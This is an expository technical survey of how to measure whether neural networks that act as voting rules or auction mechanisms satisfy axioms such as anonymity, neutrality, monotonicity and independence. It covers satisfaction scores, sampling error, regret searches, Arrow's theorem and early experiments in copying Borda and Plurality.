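# Measuring whether a learned classifier satisfies formal axioms, apart from its accuracy

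## Voting rules, axioms and classifiers

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories, such as loan applicants into good and bad risks, or candidates into winners and losers. People usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of test inputs on which its output equals the label. Because accuracy scores each output separately, it does not measure how a classifier's outputs on related inputs compare, such as whether an applicant's rating would improve if they asked for a larger loan, or whether an election would come out differently if someone shuffled the ballots.

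Social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, has exact terms for failures of that kind. Its axioms are formally stated properties that a rule should have on every input. If a rule has a written definition, one can usually prove whether it satisfies an axiom. A trained neural network has only a large set of fitted numbers, so people mostly have to test whether it does. An and Du (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that a network can accurately reproduce a rule's outputs on typical data without satisfying the axioms that define the rule.

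### How a network becomes a voting rule

A profile is the list of all voters' rankings of the alternatives, and a voting rule is a function from profiles to a non-empty set of winners. Usually the set has one member; a tie gives more. Any function of that type counts, so a classifier can be one. Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2025), in *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, build theirs as a chain of three functions:

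F(P) = d( f( e(P) ) )

Here e encodes the profile P as numbers, f is the network, and d decodes the network's output into a winning set.

The encoding writes each place on a ballot as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking the alternative ranked there. With four alternatives, the ballot "A, B, C, D" becomes 1000 0100 0010 0001. Twenty-one such ballots laid end to end make 336 numbers. Hornischer and Terzopoulou's largest set-up allows up to 77 voters and 7 alternatives, which takes 3,773 numbers, with zeros filling the places that a smaller election leaves empty.

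The network uses these numbers to compute a score for each alternative, called a logit, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns a logit z into a value between 0 and 1, and every alternative whose value exceeds 0.5 joins the winning set. Suppose the logits for A, B, C and D are 2.0, −1.0, 0.3 and −4.0. The sigmoid values are about 0.88, 0.27, 0.57 and 0.02, so A and C tie for the win. If all four values were below 0.5, there would be no winner, and the network would not, strictly, be a voting rule on that profile. Hornischer and Terzopoulou check for this and train the network to avoid it; they report that it happens with negligible probability, if at all.

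The network in *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* (Li, Shah and Giusti, 2026) outputs a probability for each candidate. Choosing the most probable candidate turns it into a rule that always returns one winner and never a tie, which limits which axioms the rule can satisfy.

### Three rules with three winners

To train such a network by example, one needs labels, and the labels come from some existing rule. The choice of rule matters a good deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* opens with this profile of 21 voters:

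| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

Plurality gives an alternative one point for each ballot that ranks it first. A gets 8 points, B 7, C 6 and D none, so A wins, although 13 of the 21 voters rank A last.

Borda uses the whole ballot. With m alternatives, a first place earns m − 1 points, a second place m − 2, and so on down to 0 for the last. A earns 8 × 3 = 24 points from its eight first places. B wins with 7 × 3 + 9 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 44 points, while C earns 38 and D earns 20.

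The Copeland rule scores pairwise contests rather than places. An alternative gets one point for each other alternative that it beats in a head-to-head majority vote. C beats A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7, so it gets three points. B has two points, D has one and A has none, so C wins.

A network that outputs {B} here is right if it learned from Borda labels and wrong if it learned from the labels of either of the other two rules. Accuracy is always measured against a rule. Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet began the dispute over which rule to use in the eighteenth century, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has settled it.

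### Axioms that a single profile can refute

Under the Pareto principle, an alternative cannot win if there is another alternative that every voter ranks above it. In the profile above, all 21 voters rank B over D, so any rule that elects D there violates the principle.

Under the Condorcet principle, an alternative that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote must be the sole winner. On this profile that alternative is C. Plurality violates the principle by electing A, and Borda by electing B. A rule that returned B and C together would also violate it.

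In some profiles, no alternative beats every other one by majority. Suppose one voter ranks A > B > C, a second ranks B > C > A, and a third ranks C > A > B. Majorities of two to one then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the Condorcet principle does not apply.

A network that copies Borda without error will violate the Condorcet principle on the 21-voter profile, because Borda itself does. An axiom violation is therefore evidence of a fault in the learning only if the copied rule satisfies the axiom.

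### Axioms that compare profiles

A voting rule F is anonymous if reordering the voters never changes the winners, that is, if F(π(P)) = F(P) for every profile P and every reordering π. The rule "elect voter 1's favourite" is not anonymous. In a two-voter election where voter 1 ranks A over B and voter 2 ranks B over A, it elects A, but it elects B if the voters trade ballots.

Neutrality requires that renaming the alternatives renames the winners in the same way: F(σ(P)) = σ(F(P)) for every renaming σ. Alphabetical tie-breaking violates it. On the same two ballots, A wins the tie. If A and B exchange names on both ballots, A still wins, although neutrality requires B to win.

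The encoding of ballots can easily break both anonymity and neutrality. When ballots are joined end to end, each voter's ballot has its own input weights, and nothing in the design forces these weights to match across voters. An and Du identify fixed voter positions as a risk to anonymity and fixed candidate positions as a risk to neutrality, and Li and colleagues observe that a plain network given a flattened profile guarantees neither axiom. One of Hornischer and Terzopoulou's networks instead turns each ranking into a vector and averages the vectors before doing anything else. Because an average doesn't depend on order, this network satisfies anonymity by construction, whatever its trained weights. Li and colleagues get both axioms by construction with a network that treats an election as a graph whose nodes are voters and candidates.

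Independence holds on a profile P if, for every winner x and loser y, y stays a loser whenever voters change their ballots without changing how each of them orders x and y. Plurality violates independence on the 21-voter profile, where A wins and C loses. Suppose the seven voters who rank B first move C up to first place. They already ranked C over A, so no voter's order of A and C changes, but C now wins with 13 first places.

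The Borda rule also fails independence. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, seven voters give A, B and C scores of 15, 14 and 13, with a fourth alternative, X, last on every ballot. Four of the voters then move X up without reordering the other three. The scores become 11, 12 and 13, so C wins instead of A. The Encyclopedia also notes that independence is a very strong condition with many critics, so a low score on it is weaker evidence against a rule than a failure of anonymity.

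A voting rule satisfies monotonicity if a winning alternative x still wins after some voters move x up their ballots without changing the order of the other alternatives. Plurality with Runoff, which holds a second round between the two alternatives with the most first places, violates monotonicity. Suppose 6 voters rank A, B, C; 5 rank C, A, B; 4 rank B, C, A; and 2 rank B, A, C. A and B advance with six first places each, and A wins the runoff 11 to 6. If the last two voters move A to first place, B drops to four first places, C replaces B in the runoff, and C beats A 9 to 8.

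Plurality, Borda and Copeland cannot fail in this way, because moving an alternative up never lowers its own score or raises a rival's. The table shows which axioms each rule satisfies on every profile.

| Axiom | Profiles needed for a check | Plurality | Borda | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto principle | one | yes | yes | yes |
| Condorcet principle | one | no | no | yes |
| Anonymity | two or more | yes | yes | yes |
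| Neutrality | two or more | yes | yes | yes |
| Monotonicity | two or more | yes | yes | yes |
| Independence | two or more | no | no | no |

### Monotonicity outside voting

Monotonicity is the axiom on this list that carries over most directly to classifiers unrelated to elections. *Talking Trees* (2025), a paper on building decision trees with language models, gives the standard definition. A model f is monotonically non-decreasing in feature i if f(x) ≤ f(x′) for any two inputs x and x′ that are equal in every other feature and have x_i ≤ x′_i. For an unfavourable feature, the condition on the outputs is instead f(x) ≥ f(x′).

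In the credit data used in *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation* (2026), which studies models trained jointly by several data holders, a longer or larger loan should not make a good rating more likely, all else equal. In its census data, more education, longer working hours or a larger capital gain should not lower the predicted probability of a high income. The paper leaves age unconstrained because income rises and then falls over a lifetime. Someone has to decide which features to constrain, and a wrong decision would make a sound model look faulty. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that regulation makes part of this decision in some fields by imposing monotonicity in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support, where a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises.

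The two forms differ in what "all else equal" can mean. A loan amount can change alone, but an alternative on a ranked ballot can move up only if another moves down, so the voting form holds only the order of the other alternatives fixed. The two forms coincide when voters give numerical scores instead of rankings. Li and colleagues define monotonicity as the requirement that a candidate's probability of winning have a non-negative derivative with respect to each voter's score for that candidate.

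### Why a labelled test set is not enough

Voting theory calls axioms that need one profile "intraprofile" and axioms that need several "interprofile". *Axiomatic Choice* (2025) traces these terms to the social choice theorist Peter Fishburn; "single-profile" and "cross-profile" are plainer terms for the same distinction. *What Voting Rules Actually Do* (Caiata, Armstrong and Larson, 2025) studies only single-profile axioms, for which the profile and the resulting winners are enough to establish a violation.

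Computer scientists who verify neural networks make the same distinction. *CertiFair* (2022), a framework for certifying the fairness of networks, explains that a single input can be a counterexample to a "trace property", while refuting a "hyperproperty" requires searching over pairs of inputs and comparing their outputs. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) classifies monotonicity as a hyperproperty.

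A labelled test set is a list of profiles, each with its correct winning set. Running the model on the list adds the model's own winning sets. For the Pareto and Condorcet principles that is plenty, and the labels are not even necessary: one can count the head-to-head majorities in a profile and see whether the model's winners respect them. For anonymity, one also needs the model's output on a reordered copy of the profile, and a random test set will almost never contain one. With 5 alternatives there are 120 possible rankings, so 55 voters can produce 120^55 profiles, more than 10^114. Even counting every reordering of a given profile as a match, the chance that a second profile drawn uniformly at random is one of them is below 1 in 10^41. (Elections with two or three voters do repeat, but they say little about the large ones.)

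Accuracy does not show whether a network satisfies an axiom. A network can be right on every profile in the test set and still violate anonymity, because it may be wrong on copies of those profiles with the voters reordered. Errors do not show that a rule violates an axiom either. Borda is anonymous, but it gets the 21-voter profile wrong when marked against Copeland labels. Only correctness on all profiles would guarantee that the network satisfies the axioms of the rule it copies, and checking this would take 10^114 tests, which is infeasible.

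To check for a cross-profile violation, the tester reorders the voters, renames the alternatives or raises the value of one feature, then runs the model again and compares the two outputs. This needs no new labels, only access to the model.

### Violations that no training can remove

Some axioms conflict, so no model can satisfy them all, however much data it is trained on. The best-known example is Arrow's theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. It concerns procedures that combine voters' rankings into one collective ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that, with three or more alternatives, no such procedure can meet all five of these conditions: it works for every possible combination of individual rankings; it always returns a ranking, never a cycle; it ranks one alternative above another whenever every voter does;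 its ranking of any two alternatives depends only on how voters rank those two; and no single voter can dictate the result.

Familiar voting rules each violate at least one of Arrow's conditions. Pairwise majority voting satisfies independence, since it ranks two alternatives using only voters' preferences between them, but it can produce a cycle of A over B, B over C and C over A. Borda always returns a ranking but violates independence. Copying one voter's ballot meets every condition except the ban on dictators. Arrow called the conditions "value judgments", so the theorem leaves open which one to drop. Hornischer and Terzopoulou take the theorem to mean that no rule, including a network, can satisfy their axioms perfectly, and they look for the best that is attainable.

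A second conflict is that no rule can be anonymous and neutral and always return exactly one winner. A case with two voters and two alternatives is enough to prove this.

Suppose voter 1 ranks A over B, voter 2 ranks B over A, and the rule, which must pick one of them, picks A. If we swap the names A and B on both ballots, the winner must be B by neutrality. But voter 1 now ranks B over A and voter 2 ranks A over B, which is the old profile with the voters in the other order, so the winner must still be A by anonymity, a contradiction. If the rule had picked B, the same argument would apply with A and B exchanged.

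The argument applies to any tied profile with two alternatives, however many voters there are, so a single-winner rule must fail at least one of anonymity and neutrality at every such profile. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (2022) defines both axioms at a particular profile, which makes it possible to count the profiles where they hold. If ten voters each rank two alternatives at random, they split five to five in 252 of 1,024 cases, so even the best possible single-winner rule violates an axiom at about a quarter of the profiles. With two alternatives and an odd number of voters, simple majority satisfies both axioms. The problem can return with three alternatives, because the three-voter cycle is as symmetric as a tie.

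The rule can avoid this problem by returning both alternatives. Feys (2026) proves a general version in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*. When some symmetry of the input exchanges two tied alternatives, a rule can only leave them tied or use something from outside the input, such as a coin flip or alphabetical order. For a network, the decoding step determines which of these happens. If a network is symmetric by construction, so that A and B get equal scores on the two-voter profile, a threshold of 0.5 admits both or neither. A decoder that must return a single highest-scoring alternative can only break the tie by the order in which the alternatives are listed. This violates neutrality, and no amount of further training would fix it.

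## How partial satisfaction is scored

Voting theorists measured how often voting rules violate axioms long before anyone trained a neural network to vote. A single profile can prove that Borda violates the Condorcet principle, but it doesn't show whether violations occur in half of elections or one in a million. Hornischer and Terzopoulou recount that Hannu Nurmi found in 1988 that Borda elects the Condorcet winner, the alternative that beats every other head to head, more often than Plurality does. *The Number of Times an Anonymous Rule Violates Independence* (Powers, 2007) shows that, with three voters and three alternatives, an anonymous rule that respects the Pareto principle and never returns a cycle satisfies independence between 1.3% and 25.5% of the time.

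*The probability of violating Arrow's conditions* (Dougherty and Heckelman, 2020) found that Borda satisfies independence more often than Copeland, and Copeland more often than Plurality. *Evaluating Fairness of Voting Systems* (Pandit and Cutrone, 2023) extended this comparison to 13 rules with up to six alternatives and 10,000 voters, simulating 10,000 profiles for each setting. Such simulations need only a rule's outputs, so they work equally well for a trained network.

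### Two scores with different denominators

Hornischer and Terzopoulou give an axiom one of three values on each profile: 1 if the rule satisfies it there, −1 if the rule violates it, and 0 if it does not apply. The Condorcet principle gets a 0 wherever no alternative beats all the others. The satisfaction degree S leaves the zeros out:

S = (profiles with value 1) / (profiles with value 1 or −1)

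Caiata and colleagues use the axiom violation rate. They set A(P, F(P)) to 1 if the output of rule F on profile P violates axiom A, and to 0 otherwise. They then add up these values over every axiom and every profile, and divide by the number of pairs:

AVR = ( Σ_A Σ_P A(P, F(P)) ) / ( number of axioms × number of profiles )

If an axiom does not apply to a profile, the pair adds nothing to the sum, but it still counts in the denominator.

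Suppose 600 of 1,000 profiles have a Condorcet winner, and a rule fails to elect it in 60 of them. The satisfaction degree (S) is 540/600, or 90%, and the violation rate (AVR) for this axiom is 60/1,000, or 6%. For a single axiom that applies to a fraction *a* of the profiles, AVR = *a* × (1 − S), so converting between the two measures requires knowing *a*.

| Share of profiles where the axiom applies | Satisfaction degree | Violation rate |
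|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 10% |
| 60% | 90% | 6% |
| 10% | 40% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 5% |

The rule in the last row breaks the axiom at every opportunity and has the lowest violation rate in the table.

A low violation rate can be misleading when an axiom rarely applies. One of the 13 axioms that Caiata and colleagues test is strong unanimity, which requires that if every voter ranks the same k alternatives on top, those k form the winning committee. With seven alternatives, committees picked at random violate it at a rate of 0.071. Committees picked to break as many axioms as possible reach only 0.076, presumably because the axiom applies to few profiles. If it applies to roughly 7.6% of profiles, random committees violate it in more than nine out of ten of those.

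Interpreting a violation rate requires knowing the best and worst possible rates. Averaged over all 13 axioms, the worst possible committees score 0.440 and the best possible 0.009. The best score isn't zero because on some profiles every committee violates at least one axiom. Random committees score 0.237, about halfway between the two. The average also counts some faults more than once. Any committee that violates strong unanimity also violates the "fixed majority" axiom, which imposes the same requirement whenever more than half of the voters agree on the top k.

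The Pareto principle applies only if all voters agree on the order of some pair of alternatives. With ten voters and five alternatives, the chance of this is below 2% under impartial culture, where each ballot is uniformly random. Hornischer and Terzopoulou draw the number of voters at random between 1 and 55 in most of their experiments. Nearly all the profiles that determine the Pareto satisfaction degree under impartial culture must therefore have fewer than ten voters, so a perfect score is weak evidence about an election with fifty.

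The independence axiom applies to a profile only if at least one alternative loses, so the rule being scored affects which profiles count. A rule that often declares a tie among all alternatives is scored only on the remaining profiles.

Pandit and Cutrone divide by all profiles, including those where the axiom doesn't apply, so a score can change a lot just because the axiom applies less often. With six alternatives, Plurality violates their Pareto condition on 63% of profiles with three voters and on 0.04% with ten. The rate falls because ten random voters hardly ever all agree on which of two alternatives is better, not because Plurality is a better rule with ten voters. Pandit and Cutrone test the whole collective ranking, in which Plurality can tie two alternatives that nobody puts first, even if everyone prefers one of them. Plurality never violates the Pareto principle when it is used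 only to pick winners.

### Sampling error

Hornischer and Terzopoulou compute each satisfaction degree from 400 profiles. If the true degree is p, an estimate from N independent profiles has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). For p = 0.8 and N = 400, this is 2 percentage points, so a measured 80% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 76% to 84%.

The standard error formula fails when the sample contains no violations, because it gives an error of zero. One can instead put an upper bound on the true violation rate v. The chance of finding no violations in 400 profiles is (1 − v)^400, which drops below 5% once v exceeds about 0.75%. A score of 100% is thus compatible with 75 violations in 10,000 elections. Caiata and colleagues test on 25,000 profiles per setting, which reduces the standard error at a score of 80% to a quarter of a percentage point and the upper bound after a sample with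 no violations to about 0.012%.

Errors of a point or two matter when people rank rules by score. Hornischer and Terzopoulou compare a network trained on axioms with Stable Voting, a recently proposed rule that scored best among the established ones. Stable Voting has the higher average over five axioms on a single run of 400 profiles (88.6% against 87.6%), but the network is ahead when the scores are averaged over five runs (88.5% against 88.1%).

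If each run drew fresh profiles, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points for one run and 0.3 for five. Both gaps are then around 1.4 standard errors, so neither is good evidence of which is better overall. The five runs do support the narrower claim that the network satisfies independence more often than Stable Voting does (on 45.9% of profiles versus 40.5%), since that gap is more than three standard errors.

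An interval computed from one network's profiles does not include variation between training runs. A second network with the same design but different random starting weights could have a different satisfaction degree. Hornischer and Terzopoulou report most results for one fixed random seed, while Caiata and colleagues train 20 networks for each configuration.

### Checks that can miss a violation

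Cross-profile axioms introduce another error that testing more profiles does not reduce. With 55 voters, a profile has 55! reorderings, about 10^73. Hornischer and Terzopoulou try 50 random ones and count anonymity as satisfied if none changes the winners. Any change they find is a real violation, but they may miss violations among the reorderings they don't try.

If a share q of the reorderings would change the winners, the chance that k random checks include at least one such reordering is 1 − (1 − q)^k.

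| Share of reorderings that break the axiom | Found by 50 checks | Found by 500 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 39% |
| 1% | 39% | 99% |
| 5% | 92% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 99% | almost 100% |

If each check has a 1% chance of exposing a violation (q = 1%), 50 checks miss it about 60% of the time. A network with q = 1% on every profile violates anonymity on all of them, so its true satisfaction degree is 0%, but its measured degree would be about 60%. Testing 400,000 profiles instead of 400 would make that measurement more precise without moving it closer to 0%.

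Testing only a sample of the possible checks can miss violations, which always biases the score upward, so the measured satisfaction degree for a cross-profile axiom estimates an upper limit on the true one. The number of checks is part of the score's definition, and a score based on 50 checks is not comparable with one based on 500. If 1% of the possible checks on a profile would reveal a violation (q = 1%), a tester needs around 300 checks for a 95% chance of finding one. Neutrality can sometimes be tested exhaustively. Five alternatives have only 120 renamings, so a tester can try them all and determine whether the axiom holds for that profile.

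Independence is harder to score because there are so many profiles to compare. For each pair of alternatives, Pandit and Cutrone generate 500 random profiles that preserve each voter's preference between the two, and record a violation if the collective order of the pair ever changes. With c alternatives and v voters, there are (c!/2)^v such profiles. Three voters and three alternatives give 27, and 500 random draws will almost certainly include them all. Ten voters and four alternatives give about 62 billion, so 500 draws cover only a tiny fraction.

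In the smallest case, with three voters and three alternatives, one can work out the right answer by hand. Suppose two voters prefer A to B and the third prefers B to A. Under Borda, A and B tie if the first two rank A directly above B and the third ranks C between B and A. Otherwise A leads. The result therefore depends on where C stands whenever voters disagree about a pair, so Borda satisfies independence only if all three ballots are identical. With uniformly random ballots, the probability of this is 6/216, or 2.8%. Pandit and Cutrone measured 2.65%, well within sampling error.

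Pandit and Cutrone's procedure also found more violations than Dougherty and Heckelman's, by around 20 percentage points for Copeland and for Coombs, a rule that repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the most last places. Pandit and Cutrone also give a three-voter counterexample to the earlier study's conclusion that Copeland cannot violate independence if a majority of voters have identical rankings. Two voters rank A, B, C and the third ranks B, C, A, which makes the Copeland order A, B, C. If one of the first two switches to C, A, B, no voter's ranking of A relative to B has changed, but the majorities now form a cycle and all three alternatives tie.

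A rule's score can depend heavily on how satisfaction is checked. Hornischer and Terzopoulou report that Borda satisfies independence on 37% of profiles under impartial culture. In Pandit and Cutrone's simulations, also under impartial culture but with four alternatives and ten or more voters, Borda violated it on essentially all profiles. The tests differ in several ways. Hornischer and Terzopoulou check only whether a losing alternative starts to win, they try 256 comparison profiles for each pair of winner and loser, and their sample includes elections with very few voters and alternatives. Neither figure is wrong, but a score for Borda's independence is meaningful only when these details are specified.

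### Regret in learned auctions

Random checks are likely to miss rare violations, but one can also search for them deliberately. Researchers have done this longest with auctions. An auction mechanism takes bids and determines who gets which items and what each bidder pays. It is incentive compatible if no bidder can gain by misreporting what the items are worth to them. Like anonymity, this condition compares the output on one input with the outputs on others.

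Since RegretNet in 2019, researchers have trained networks to run auctions with several items, for which nobody knows the best mechanism in general. Many of these networks satisfy incentive compatibility only approximately, and the usual measure of the shortfall is regret, the most that a bidder could gain by lying:

Regret_i(v) = max over v′_i of u_i(v_i, (v′_i, v_−i)) − u_i(v_i, (v_i, v_−i))

v_i is bidder i's true valuation, v′_i is a possible lie, v_−i stands for the other bids, and u_i is the bidder's utility, the value of the items won minus the payment. If a single item is sold to the highest bidder at the price of their own bid, a bidder who values it at 10 and faces a rival bid of 6 gains nothing by bidding 10. Bidding just over 6 would gain almost 4, so the regret is almost 4. A tester who tries only a bid of 9 as the lie will report a regret of only 1.

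With many items, the tester cannot try every lie. If each bid can take Q values and there are m items, a bidder has Q^m possible reports, or 10^30 for a thousand values and ten items. Testers therefore start from L random lies and improve each one in R small steps, following the gradient of the bidder's utility. You, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) found in *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* that every research group used its own settings. RegretNet's evaluation uses 1,000 starting points and 2,000 steps, while that of RegretFormer, a later network, uses one starting point and 1,000 steps. They then tested three networks with each other's settings, on auctions with three bidders and ten items. Each column of the table gives the regret found in one network, in thousandths.

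| Search settings | Regret in RegretNet | Regret in ALGnet | Regret in RegretFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet's | 1.62 | 4.78 | 10.59 |
| ALGnet's | 0.40 | 1.56 | 144.02 |
| RegretFormer's | 1.55 | 3.89 | 5.17 |

RegretFormer's regret is 28 times as high under ALGnet's search as under its own. ALGnet's search takes much smaller steps than the other two, and here the smaller steps evidently lead to lies that larger ones miss. But the same search finds only a quarter of RegretNet's regret, so one cannot pick the strongest search and use it everywhere.

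Searches that use more computation find more regret but take longer. For ALGnet with 300 starting points, the regret found rises from 0.14 thousandths after 100 steps to 1.56 after 300, the default, and 4.67 after 2,000. With five bidders, the fastest search took 3 hours and found 0.15 thousandths, while the most thorough took 217 hours and found 5.24.

Every figure here is a lower bound on the true regret, since each lie the search finds does increase the bidder's utility. You et al. cross-check these figures with another lower bound that takes less computation. They let the bidder lie about one item at a time, which takes Q × m trials instead of Q^m, and take the largest gain. Full regret can't be smaller than this, because lies about one item are among the lies available. If a gradient search finds a smaller gain, it has missed a better lie. The bound is loose where a profitable lie must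 change several bids together, so they also use the best single-item lies as starting points for the gradient search.

An and Du observe that a stronger search still depends on the type of attack the tester chose, and a network can end up fitted to that type. A voting network could likewise end up fitted to one search for harmful reorderings if its developers used that search in both training and evaluation.

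### Frequency, size and distance

Satisfaction degrees and violation rates measure how often an axiom fails, and regret measures by how much. A network that elects every alternative with a value above 0.5 might give A 0.51 on one profile and 0.49 on a reordered copy. This counts as a full violation of anonymity, as would a drop from 0.99 to 0.01. Average regret doesn't show how often failures occur. An average of 0.005 may mean a gain of 0.005 in every auction, which few bidders would bother to pursue, or a gain of 0.5 in one auction out of a hundred.

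Property testing, a branch of theoretical computer science, defines a function's distance from a property as the smallest share of its outputs that would have to change for the property to hold everywhere. *Relative-error monotonicity testing* (Chen, De and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard method for testing monotonicity, the edge tester, which applies to a function f whose inputs and output are each 0 or 1. The tester picks a random input x, switches one of its features from 0 to 1 to get y, and rejects f if f(x) = 1 and f(y) = 0. It accepts f after enough repetitions without a violation.

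Such a tester has one-sided error: it never rejects a monotone function, but it may accept one that isn't. A theorem links the frequency of violations to the function's distance from monotonicity. If making f monotone requires changing at least a share ε of its 2^n outputs, then at least ε2^(n−1) of the n2^(n−1) neighbouring pairs violate monotonicity, so each test finds a violation with probability at least ε/n. For 20 features and ε = 1%, that probability is at least 1 in 2,000, and about 2,200 tests give a two-in-three chance of catching any function at least that far from monotone.

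The theorem also gives an upper bound on the distance from monotonicity. If a classifier has n features and a share r of neighbouring pairs violates monotonicity, the distance is at most n × r. It is at least r/2, because changing one output can repair at most n pairs. For 20 features and r = 0.1%, the distance is between 0.05% and 2%.

Two classifiers with 20 features show how wide the range is. One approves exactly those applicants who lack the first feature, although this feature ought to count in their favour. Among pairs of applicants that differ in a single feature, only those that differ in the first violate monotonicity, so the violation frequency is 1 in 20, or 5%. Repairing this classifier would mean changing half of its outputs. At the other extreme, a classifier that approves everyone except the single applicant with all 20 favourable features can be repaired by changing one output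 in a million.

Distance to the nearest monotone function is a misleading measure when positive outputs are rare. A classifier that flags one input in a thousand differs from the constant function "never flag" on only 0.1% of inputs. That constant function is monotone, so the classifier counts as nearly monotone whichever inputs it flags. The violation rate suffers from a similar dilution. Chen and colleagues divide the number of outputs that would have to change by the number of positive inputs instead of the number of all inputs. Their tester must be given random positive examples, because searching for them blindly could take a huge number of queries.

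When a network learns to copy a voting rule that satisfies an axiom, its accuracy limits its distance from the nearest function that satisfies the axiom. A network that matches Borda on 97% of profiles differs from the nearest neutral function on at most 3% of them, because Borda is neutral. Its satisfaction degree for neutrality can still be far below 97%, since a profile fails if even one renaming of the candidates violates neutrality.

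### Quantitative versions of Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem shows that certain conditions on voting procedures must sometimes conflict, but not how often. Suppose each of n voters picks one of the six rankings of three alternatives uniformly at random. Mossel (2012) points out that any procedure satisfying independence and unanimity, other than a dictatorship, then returns a cycle with probability at least 6^(−n), because at least one of the 6^n possible profiles must produce one. For ten voters this is about one in 60 million. The bound shrinks so quickly as n grows that, by itself, it doesn't show that cycles are likely enough to matter in a large election.

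The true bound is much higher. If a procedure satisfies independence, disagrees with every dictatorship on at least a share ε of profiles, and, for any two alternatives, ranks each above the other with probability at least ε, then the probability of a cycle is at least some positive δ that depends on ε but not on the number of voters. Gil Kalai had earlier proved a similar result for procedures that rank each pair either way with equal probability, and Mossel removed that restriction.

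Pairwise majority voting satisfies independence exactly, but in Pandit and Cutrone's simulations with 10,000 voters and three alternatives, it failed to produce a consistent ranking on 9% of profiles. A designer who insists on independence can bring this figure close to zero only by moving towards a dictatorship or by nearly fixing the order of some pair of alternatives in advance. The theorem concerns collective rankings, so it does not directly limit the scores of networks that return only a winning set, but it gives reason to doubt that axioms conflict only in rare profiles.

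### The choice of profiles

Every frequency so far is an average over profiles, so it depends on how the profiles are drawn. In the example with three voters and three alternatives, Borda satisfies independence only on unanimous profiles, which make up 2.8% of the total under impartial culture. A common alternative, impartial anonymous culture, gives every combination of ballots the same probability, regardless of who cast which ballot. Six of the 56 combinations are unanimous, so the satisfaction degree rises to 10.7%, close to the 10.9% that Pandit and Cutrone measured.

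The gap persists in large elections. With 10,000 voters and three alternatives, Borda violated independence on every profile tested under impartial culture and on 84% under the anonymous version. Independent random voters split almost evenly. In 95% of head-to-head contests among 10,000 of them, each alternative gets within about 100 votes of 5,000, so moving a third alternative in their rankings can easily reverse the result. The anonymous version produces many more landslides, which are harder to overturn.

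More agreement among voters can also raise a violation rate. Caiata and colleagues find that most rules violate more axioms on highly structured profiles, such as those where all voters have the same ranking, than on random ones. More axioms apply when voters agree, so a rule can violate more of them.

The ranking of rules can also change with the distribution from which ballots are drawn. In Hornischer and Terzopoulou's five-run averages, their network and Stable Voting are too close to separate under impartial culture. Under the urn model, where each ballot drawn makes identical ballots more likely later, Stable Voting scores 87.8% and the network 86.8%, a difference of more than three standard errors.

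Some researchers avoid sampling error by counting profiles exactly. In *Analyzing the Practical Relevance of Voting Paradoxes*, Brandt, Geist and Strobel combine Ehrhart theory, an exact counting technique, with simulations and data from real elections. Exact counting still requires choosing a distribution, and real data are scarce. Caiata and colleagues found too few suitable profiles for training in PrefLib, a public library of human preference data, so they used those profiles only for testing.

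A network's score depends on the distribution of profiles it was trained on as well as the one it is tested on. Hornischer and Terzopoulou, like Caiata and colleagues, generally test a network on the same distribution they trained it on. Borda applies the same formula to any profile, so its score on a new distribution can be computed in advance. A network may score much lower on unfamiliar profiles than on familiar ones, and the only way to find out is to test it on them.

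## Networks trained to copy Plurality, Borda and Copeland

Early experiments with vote-counting networks mostly tested which known rule a trained network resembles. Burka, Puppe and colleagues (2016), in *Neural networks would ‘vote’ according to Borda’s Rule*, used multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), a basic kind of neural network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The elections were small, with 7, 9 or 11 voters and 3, 4 or 5 alternatives. In the main experiment, the networks were also small, with 5 or 15 units between input and output, and they were trained on at most 10,000 labelled profiles.

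The encoding breaks each ballot into pairwise comparisons. For each pair of alternatives, a 1 means the voter prefers the first alternative in the pair, and a 0 means the reverse. With the pairs in the order AB, AC, AD, BC, BD, CD, the ballot "A, D, B, C" becomes 111100. Eleven such ballots make 66 numbers.

Burka and colleagues first tested two axioms, unanimity and the Pareto principle. Unanimity requires an alternative at the top of every ballot to be the sole winner. Networks trained on profiles with a unanimous favourite picked it out on every test profile. For the Pareto principle, they used profiles in which every voter ranks some alternative y below another alternative x, and labelled each profile with y. With three alternatives and impartial culture, the networks identified y more than 99% of the time, and with four alternatives 94% to 96% of the time. With five alternatives, 11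 voters and 20,000 training profiles, accuracy fell to 73% for a network with 15 hidden units and 85% for one with 30. Training on 50,000 profiles raised accuracy to 89% but took almost a week of computing.

These results show that a network can learn to recognise a unanimous favourite or a dominated alternative when that is its only task. They are weak evidence about whether a network trained on Plurality winners would avoid choosing a dominated alternative, because Burka and colleagues trained separate networks for the two tasks.

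### The pull towards Borda

In the main experiment, Burka and colleagues trained separate networks on Condorcet, Borda and Plurality winners. They then compared the networks' choices on 1,000 new profiles with the winners under several rules. The table shows how often networks trained on Plurality winners chose a winner under each of three rules.

| Alternatives | Voters | Plurality | Borda | Copeland |
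|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 87.4% | 97.4% | 91.8% |
| 4 | 9 | 79.3% | 93.3% | 87.7% |
| 5 | 11 | 72.3% | 94.4% | 89.3% |

Networks trained only on Plurality winners agreed with Borda more often than with Plurality, by 10 percentage points in the smallest elections and 22 in the largest. They did so despite scoring that favours Plurality, since a network gets credit for choosing any of several tied winners and Plurality produces more ties on these profiles than Borda or Copeland.

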